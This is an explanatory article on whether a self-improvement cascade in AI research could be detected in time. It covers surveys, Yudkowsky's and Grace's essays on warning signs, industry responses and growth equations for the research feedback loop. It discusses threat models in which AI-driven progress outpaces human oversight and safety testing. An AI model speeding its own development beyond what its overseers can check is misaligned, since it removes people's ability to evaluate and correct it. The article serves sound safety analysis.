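# The "fire alarm" problem for AI: could a self-improvement cascade be seen before it is too late?

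## What is the "fire alarm" problem for self-improving AI?

The "fire alarm" problem for self-improving AI is the problem of recognising, early enough to act, that AI's own contribution has begun to speed up AI progress. Companies that build AI systems already use them for part of the research behind the next generation. If that contribution became large enough, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, even without more researchers or machines, and progress could become too fast for the people responsible for checking the results. Nobody yet knows how large the contribution would have to be, and it is unclear whether the people closest to the work would notice when it reached that level.

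In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", and 20 of them rated the risk severe and urgent, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The sample was small, and saying that something could happen is a weak claim. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, make a fuller case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They fear that some threats would grow faster than the defences against them. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine still needs factories, transport and someone to give each dose. People who no longer do the research might lose the ability to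 find faults in it, and a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

### How AI helps to build AI

Making a new AI model is largely software work. Researchers write the training code, run experiments to compare training methods, monitor training runs that can last months, and decide what to try next. AI agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out multi-step tasks, now do a good part of this work. The *Technical primer* published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

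The agents' success rate varies widely by task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has data up to October, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Now suppose one of the experiments reveals a cheaper way to train models. The company uses it to train its next model, which is more capable as a result, and then puts that model to work on the research. The new model can do more of the tasks and do them better, so the next round starts with more research capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) labels the successive models AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, and calls the time one cycle takes the generation time.

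Parts of this are old. Ord mentions work from 2016 that used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and work from 2022 that used it to find a faster way of multiplying matrices. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes the same point in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), saying that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. But agents can now take on more of a project. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes a case in which people at Anthropic set agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after more than 800 combined hours of work.

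A program can tune a piece of software a thousand times without getting better at tuning, so repetition alone does not make a loop of this kind. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) therefore asks whether a gain also increases the system's capacity to produce further gains. He concludes that existing studies show this in limited settings but do not yet establish reliably accelerating improvement.

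### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that such a loop might run away is older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

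The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in Good's claim, because he gives a reason to think that the loop can close but doesn't say how strong it would be once closed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same passage and objects that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

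A made-up example shows how much depends on the former. Suppose a new system doubles the amount of research done in a month. If the next improvement of the same size takes one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and if the pattern holds, the one after that comes sooner still. If it takes three times as much research, it arrives in one and a half times the time, so progress slows even though no human has held it up. Such diminishing returns are common. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

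A bottleneck is a scarce input that holds up all the others. It might be hardware for experiments, good data, or a task AI cannot do, such as judging which ideas are worth testing. It might also be time, because a laboratory that has ideas ten times as fast must still wait for a three-month training run to end. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence mixed and in places indirect.

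### Recursive self-improvement, full automation and a cascade

People often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. OpenAI uses it for the process of AI accelerating the development of future AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of June 2026, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". AISI's usage is close to Anthropic's. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already happening in OpenAI's sense, but may never happen in Anthropic's. The broader meaning is more convenient because it keeps full automation distinct from acceleration, and each needs its own evidence. Ord uses the broader meaning, and includes both loops that explode and loops that fizzle out.

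| Term | Meaning | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems, which then contribute more | Under way for years, at first in a mild form |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all of the research, with no human intervention | Not reached |
| Self-improvement cascade | AI progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing hardware | Below the required strength in a rough estimate of September 2026 by Cunningham and colleagues, who think the loop is strengthening |
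| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less | Has not happened |

Full automation can happen without a cascade, as in the example where each improvement takes three times as much research as the last. A cascade can also happen without full automation, which is easier to miss. Cunningham and colleagues, who call a cascade "self-sustaining acceleration", define it with human labour held constant rather than removed. A research staff of fixed size could therefore be inside a cascade if its AI tools improved fast enough, so waiting for the last researcher to become unnecessary would be a poor test. A fire alarm would need to detect when the loop becomes strong enough for a cascade. In the economists' models, this happens when a 1% gain in AI methods raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%.

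"Intelligence explosion" also has rival definitions. The table uses the one from Chan and colleagues, which is stated in years and months. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which happens in some equations but which no laboratory will ever observe. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and he takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality at some earlier date. The definition in years and months is better for an alarm because an observer could at least try to check it against a calendar, though Chan and colleagues concede that there is still no precise test.

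They also hold that a cascade is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion that runs on software alone. The strength of the feedback can change as AI improves, so a cascade might run for a while and then stall on a new bottleneck.

### Why software is the main concern

A feedback loop can run through hardware as well as methods. AI already helps design chips, and better chips can run better AI. That loop takes years, because a new chip has to be manufactured and then needs a building and a power supply. But an improved model can run on computers that are already operating, so the company can use it in research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out.

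Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. An AI company divides its compute between training new models, running finished ones and conducting research experiments. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one simple measure, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures capability by combining results from many tests into one score per model. The evaluator METR instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own estimate but consider both measures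 flawed.

Software progress matters so much because it can enlarge an AI workforce without new hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce might be. OpenAI's machines can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on jobs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction, while leading companies employ thousands. This estimate holds only if AI of expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's models, which nobody can know yet. Chan and colleagues worry about growth without new chips because, after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce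 a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Fixed hardware may still severely limit a software loop, since new methods need experiments and experiments need compute. But the loop avoids the long delay for construction, which also makes it much less visible. Chip factories and data centres are large, slow to build and hard to conceal, so outsiders can count them. A software loop could speed up inside buildings that look the same from one month to the next. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely behind closed doors.

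### Two kinds of alarm, and three questions

"Fire alarm" can mean a smoke detector or the bell that rings in the corridor. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) meant the bell. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky remarked that the bell is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

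A detector for a cascade would be a measurement, such as one showing a company's methods improving faster while its staff and hardware stay the same. A common signal would be an event or announcement after which governments, rival companies and the public all knew that the others had taken notice. Either can occur without the other. A few employees might watch an internal figure climb and tell nobody, or a spectacular accident might frighten everyone without showing how strong the self-improvement loop had become.

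The detection problem is whether anyone can locate the threshold for a self-improvement cascade beforehand, whether anyone would notice crossing it, and whether they would notice in time. Knowing the threshold in advance would be the best protection, because a company or government could then stop before reaching it or prepare. But the number of chips and the design of the model don't determine the threshold on their own. The strength of the self-improvement loop also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much AI adds to research, so two companies with identical hardware could be on opposite sides of the threshold.

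Without knowing where the threshold is, observers have to infer from its effects that it has been crossed. AI progress is already fast, and a company that buys more chips or hires more people will also speed up. Observers have to subtract those contributions to estimate how much AI itself has added, and the companies hold most of the necessary figures. Chan and colleagues want governments and auditors to receive these figures, including the share of research contributions made by AI systems and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some indicators would change before the threshold is crossed and others only afterwards, and the early ones are far more useful.

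Even a correct measurement could come too late. AISI warns that faster research could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards, just as the need for that work grew. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, because once an explosion begins "the window for action may close". The length of that window depends on the generation time, and on how long it takes a company to halt its own research or a government to make it do so.

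## Would people recognise and act on a warning?

An early measurement does no good if everyone who sees it waits for somebody else to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2017 essay that people would do this. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. Most of his argument also applies to a self-improvement cascade, because its early signs would be ambiguous too.

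### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that fire alarms get people to leave a building even though they are poor evidence of a fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there had been an actual fire. He thinks alarms work because they create common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Smoke under a door doesn't create common knowledge, so people hesitate when they see it.

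If Yudkowsky is right, people who think the danger is too uncertain to act on are actually held back by how they would look. He suggests a test for someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and finds this too vague to act on. They can imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then seems easy, the vagueness wasn't what was stopping them.

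Yudkowsky argues that even experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. Experts also judge a problem's difficulty by their current tools, although better tools may soon make it easy.

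People outside the leading project are even worse placed to recognise a warning. Three months before the chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because he had all the project's information. Other physicists lacked that information, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, researchers made a large advance on the schemas but still fell short of 80%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that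 the panel's confidence about the distant future did not rest on any worked-out model.

He concludes that no sign short of AGI itself will convince everybody, because someone will always be able to argue that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. Anyone who waits for an agreed signal before preparing will therefore wait too long. People should start now, he argues, as they would if they saw a spaceship due to land in thirty years. He also thinks a society that has ignored a danger this large is unlikely to become competent because of another ambiguous sign.

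The historical part of the argument is weaker than the social part. Yudkowsky picked Wright and Fermi because their forecasts were wrong, and he does not count the forecasts that came true. Their misses also do not prove bad judgement. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs arrive by luck in this way, even good forecasters will be surprised, and their forecasts will give no warning. A cascade may be easier to anticipate than the first flight was, because the strength of a self-improvement loop could rise gradually, and observers could try to track it.

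### The smoke-filled room

The evidence for the social part is an experiment by the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968), described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire as smoke began to enter the room. Some were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to show no concern. The table combines figures from a psychology textbook published by CNM, a New Mexico community college, with Latane and Darley's account of the actors, quoted in Alex's (2008) *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

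| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students within four minutes |
| Three students | 12% of groups within four minutes, and three of the eight groups in the end |
| One student and two passive actors | One student in ten within six minutes |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as the students who were alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of the groups, but somebody did in only 38%. The nine students who stayed in the room with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on their questionnaires.

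Embarrassment explains only part of this. Students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, but in the groups nobody noticed it for more than twenty. Many of those who didn't report it had also explained it away. *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes Latane and Darley's account of the interviews afterwards, in which students said they had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning or smog. Two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room.

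So a group can miss a warning, misread it, or understand it and keep quiet. Common knowledge would fix only the last of these. Grace also mentions an earlier experiment in which people heard someone in another room having a seizure. They were less likely to help if they believed others had heard it too. Nobody could see what they did, so fear of looking foolish doesn't explain this well. Perhaps they assumed somebody else would deal with it, and companies and governments could easily assume the same about each other.

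The experiment was small, with eight groups and ten students placed with actors, and its result does not apply to every emergency. A study of video footage from several countries, quoted on the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually intervene in aggressive conflicts, and that a victim is more likely to get help when more people are present. But an assault is usually much easier to recognise than smoke that might be steam, and a few months of unusually fast AI progress would be more like the smoke.

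### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts for the sake of argument that people underreact to danger when others are watching. She rejects the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from this, starting with his account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also sounding, but people whose companions stayed calm still remained in the room. The psychologist in the film told her that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up, so it is little more than an anecdote. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died when a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979. All were from the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms.

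Grace thinks fire alarms work for several reasons, and that waking people who are asleep is probably a major one. In schools and dormitories, she thinks they work mostly because of authority. Someone decided long ago, when they were in no danger and nobody was watching, that everyone must leave when the alarm rings. Students who walk out are following that rule, so leaving doesn't show how frightened they are.

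Her larger disagreement is about whether people need an alarm at all. When a real group smells smoke, she says, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another says yes, a third gets up to look, and the concern grows or fades with what they find. She thinks societies behave similarly. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the United States National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them had raised concerns, and other scientists opposed them to the end. Neither case had a moment when everybody suddenly agreed. By 2021 AI had reached a similar stage without an alarm. In a survey that Grace helped to run, the median machine-learning researcher gave advanced AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as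 human extinction.

On this view, Yudkowsky is also wrong to expect the same uncertainty until the end. Evidence accumulates, and some people speak up early despite the ridicule, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. Once enough people have done so, others can join them out of conformity.

Grace makes a good case that alarms of Yudkowsky's kind are rare. But their absence could still do harm, because a gradual rise in concern is enough only when the danger is also slow. Scientists and governments had years to argue about the ozone layer, whereas an intelligence explosion would by definition pack years of AI progress into months. Grace seems to recognise this problem, writing in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people are and suspects that the moment when everyone acts together will come too late. She and Yudkowsky are therefore closer than their essays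 suggest on whether people would act in time, which is the question that matters most for a cascade.

Yudkowsky and Grace differ more usefully over what to do. Yudkowsky tells individuals to stop waiting for an alarm. Grace adds that fire alarms are things people build, and that they could build one for AI. This would mean choosing something to measure before anyone is under pressure, persuading a respected authority that it matters, and agreeing which precaution to take if the measurement reaches a certain level. AI companies' formal trigger points are an attempt at this. The difficulty is getting people to agree on what to measure.

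### Milestones that came and went

People have a poor record of recognising warnings about AI. Some had said that a computer victory at the board game Go would come shortly before AGI. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo won, others replied that Go must have been easier than everyone had thought. People had reacted similarly in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

The sceptics had a point both times. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. Each success is then evidence both that AI has progressed and that the test was a bad one, and observers can stress either. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* concludes that AI systems have since reached the proposed benchmarks, but that most people did not take this as a sign that AGI was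 near.

The same explainer treats the release of ChatGPT as a partial exception, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and drew much more attention to AI safety. This fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's, because many people became more concerned at once without anyone first having to prove anything about AGI. But ChatGPT's popularity gave no indication of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

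### What AI researchers would count as a warning

The best evidence on whether insiders now agree on a signal comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the study behind the survey figures that Semafor reported. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, which milestones would indicate a rapid acceleration, and whether there should be "red lines" that trigger a strong response.

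People who give up an hour to discuss automated AI research probably take it more seriously than those who decline, so the 20 who rated the risk severe and urgent cannot stand for the whole field. The spread of answers about milestones is more informative, because even this self-selected group did not converge. Coding ability was the most common suggestion, and it came up only eight times. The concrete proposals included:

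- a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's measure;
- a program of 10,000 lines with no errors;
- an AI system that trains a model of modest size almost without human help;
- an AI system that invents a new training method and shows that it works at large scale;
- a tenfold uplift to the output of AI researchers;
- a model whose workings nobody can understand.

These events would not all happen together. An agent might train a modest model by a known recipe long before AI research came near the threshold. Some participants would look for the day when "researchers are not needed anymore", but a cascade could begin well before that. One researcher at a leading company objected to looking for a single moment, because the change seemed to him gradual and already under way.

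A forecaster in the study explained that a better list would not solve the problem, because the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to mark. A score on a named test is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. People actually fear "autonomous self-improvement", which nobody knows how to measure. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. Some feared that a line set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would be useless when it was needed. Several of the doubters preferred requiring companies to report what their systems were doing.

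In the interviews, a PhD student also said that an academic who raises the subject risks being called "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher had the impression that academics feared for their funding. By contrast, everyone from the leading companies described regular discussions at work, which several said their superiors encouraged. So the fear of embarrassment that Yudkowsky describes is real, but inside the companies the social pressure seems to have reversed and now favours discussion, much as Grace would predict once the worried people have become a group of their own.

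The people most ready to raise an alarm work for companies that gain from a reputation for powerful technology, and some participants suspected those companies of exaggerating for investors. Academics have less to gain, but they also see less of what the companies are developing, and may soon see even less. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release systems capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, outsiders will lack information that insiders have, like the physicists who did not know what Fermi knew.

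### Forecasters disagree about what the signs mean

Informed people still disagree widely about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events of many kinds. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 8%. With only 18 participants, neither estimate deserves much weight. The disagreement that prompted the survey matters more than these estimates. Researchers were getting better at measuring AI's ability to do AI research, but still disagreed considerably about what the measurements implied.

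The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a larger panel. The median expert expected AI to manage software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups therefore expect about two decades between the eight-hour milestone and AGI, so they would not necessarily treat it as a warning if AI passed that milestone tomorrow. Yet one of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed used the same measure to judge how much time was left, counting the doublings until AI could manage 40-hour tasks.

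The panel may also be slow to notice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Yudkowsky expected this error, and these results are more systematic evidence of it than an anecdote about the Wright brothers.

Some insiders expect far less time. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His forecast is about full automation, which could happen without a cascade, so it does not directly contradict the panel's dates for AGI or the lower odds in METR's pilot. But someone who believed Clark would want governments to prepare at once, rather than take the extra decade that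 the median expert's forecast might reasonably allow.

Axios also called Clark's announcement "a positioning play", because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible company. The caution is fair, but it shows how little outsiders can do with such a warning. Anthropic would have a reason to publish it whether or not it was true, so publication alone is weak evidence. Figures that others could check would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic promised in the same announcement to publish more detail about how much AI tools had sped up its own work.

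### The warnings of 2026

Events have since tested one of Yudkowsky's predictions, that the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying even when almost every piece of AGI was in place. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

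This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view, at least if AGI is now close. So is the paper by Chan and colleagues, in which Hinton, Bengio and employees of several AI companies put their names to a public warning about an intelligence explosion. None of them waited for an undisputed sign, and their reputations do not seem to have suffered. Concern spread from a few people to those at the top of the field, as Grace said it would.

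But this agreement was far from common knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Yudkowsky was right on this point, since powerful people still read the situation differently despite very prominent warnings.

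Some action followed, but it was modest. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI also paused some of its training after security incidents. On 29 September Trump and six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Someone who agrees with Grace could call the accord another turn of the ratchet, in the same month as Amodei's essay. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a society that took the danger seriously would have done more than ask the companies to supervise themselves.

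The autumn also showed a limit of the metaphor that both essays use. Leaving a burning building takes a few minutes and is just as safe alone as in a crowd, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the danger remains if they carry on. Amodei, Altman and Musk had each declared their concern where the others could see it, so embarrassment can hardly have held them back. Anthropic and OpenAI began by admitting evaluators, which a company can do by itself. A common pace needs the consent of competitors, and probably of governments, which an alarm cannot secure.

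A rehearsal might help more. People leave when a bell rings partly because they have practised doing so since childhood, and the person in the vest can move a crowd because everyone already accepts the role. One question in the research agenda that Clark's institute published in May 2026 is how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The agenda also includes the idea of a channel between rival states, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Participants in a drill would have to say beforehand which measurement would make them act and who would have the authority to order a halt, so any disagreement over either would emerge while there was still time to settle it.

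## What makes a self-improvement loop accelerate by itself?

A feedback loop can keep itself going if each round produces at least as much as the round before. Nuclear engineers rely on this condition to run reactors, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first reactor to explain what it would mean for AI. He notes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and says he is not arguing by analogy. The example is useful because it shows what a threshold is, and how someone could see it coming, in a process that people fully understand.

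### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and others escape from the pile. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next round. Adding bricks raised k, because each neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before escaping.

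A few uranium atoms split on their own, so the pile always contains some fresh neutrons. If k is 0.5, each fresh neutron leads on average to half a neutron in the next round, a quarter in the round after, and so on. The total, counting the fresh neutron itself, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1−k).

| k | Total neutrons per fresh neutron, 1/(1−k) | Inverse of the total, 1−k |
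|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

The total rises slowly at first and then very steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Its inverse is much easier to extrapolate because it falls towards zero, reaching it exactly when k reaches 1. Suppose the inverse is 0.17 after the 40th layer of an imaginary pile and 0.07 after the 50th. It is falling by 0.01 per layer, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero at layer 57, and the builders know this seven layers in advance. They don't need to count every neutron, because a counter that detects a fixed share of them gives a line that reaches zero at the same layer.

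According to Yudkowsky, Fermi had calculated that the real pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. As the team added layer 57, they held the reaction back with wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Then they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and settled at a new height, as it must while k is below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

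At that point k was only 1.0006. At 0.06% growth per round, the reaction took about 1,155 rounds to double. The doubling took two minutes, so an average round lasted about a tenth of a second. Nearly all the neutrons were far quicker than that, but about 0.6% came out later, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so their delay limited how fast it could grow.

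If the quick neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 16,000-fold rise would have taken less than a second and a half. Nobody can pull a cadmium rod into place in that time. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the margin between a reaction that just sustains itself with the help of delayed neutrons and one that does so on quick neutrons alone at 0.65%. Fermi knew about the margin and stayed well inside it.

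In Chicago, the value of k determined whether the reaction would sustain itself, and the length of a round determined how long anyone had to respond. A self-improvement loop in AI has counterparts to both.

### From neutrons to research

Yudkowsky described what different values of k might mean for AI. If k is well below 1, an AI's attempts to improve itself produce smaller and smaller gains until progress stops. One argument for such a low k is that many problems need exponentially more computing power for each further improvement, so a system that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. If k is slightly above 1, progress resembles the growth of the world economy, where people have long reinvested the results of their inventions without causing an explosion. In support of a k far above 1, he points out that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves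 bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI might do the equivalent.

None of these arguments gives a way to calculate k. In 2013 Yudkowsky left the growth curve as an open problem, and economists have since approached it with an equation that they first used for ordinary technology. Chan and colleagues apply it to a company in which AI already does all the research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of the company's AI software.
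- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- E is research labour, counted as the number of researchers that the AI systems are worth.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements in a month. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep improving A by the same percentage every month. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as A rises.

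When the researchers are human, E grows only when the company hires, but when they are AIs, it grows along with A. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Better software might reduce the computing power needed to run AI, so the same machines could run proportionally more AI researchers. Or it might reduce the computing power needed to train AI, so the company could train a more capable system on the same machines. The second route less clearly makes E proportional to A, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in capability is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption potentially questionable.

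If E is proportional to A, it can be written as cA, where c is a constant. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which the software improves in a given time:

(dA/dt)/A = c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if the exponent λ−β is positive. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

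Suppose λ is 0.8. Each time A doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, who would make about 1.74 times as many improvements if new ideas were no harder to find. If β is 0.5 (r = 1.6), the added difficulty cancels only part of this gain, and the next doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If β is 1.2 (r = 0.67), the difficulty more than cancels the gain, and the next doubling takes 32% longer. Central estimates of r for AI research are above 1, but most of their error ranges extend below 1.

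r cannot stay above 1 forever, because AI will eventually run into physical limits. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* responds to the people who sometimes find this reassuring by pointing out that a bullet's speed is also limited, yet it still goes through skin. Physical limits might stop AI progress just above today's level or far above it, and the equation doesn't show which.

### The loop gain

r describes a company whose AI does all the research, and no such company exists. While people still do some of the research, an improvement in AI adds less to the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and measure each with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

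- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that the company gets for each 1% of growth in research effort, once the pace has settled. It equals λ/β.
- The effect of capability on research effort, s, is the percentage that a 1% more capable AI adds to the effort.
- The effect of efficiency on capability, e, is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

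The loop gain, G, is the product of all three:

G = (λ/β) × s × e

(Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase "loop gain" only for s × e, but a name for the whole product is more useful here.)

To see why the threshold is at G = 1, suppose that efficiency, A, rises by 1%. This changes the speed of improvement in two ways. Methods that are already better change it by 1−β per cent, just as in the equation above. AI also becomes more capable by e per cent, which adds s × e per cent to research effort and so λ × s × e per cent to the speed. But A itself is now 1% higher, so the growth rate rises only if the speed has gone up by more than 1%:

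(1−β) + λ × s × e > 1

Taking 1−β from both sides and dividing by β leaves (λ/β) × s × e > 1, which is G > 1.

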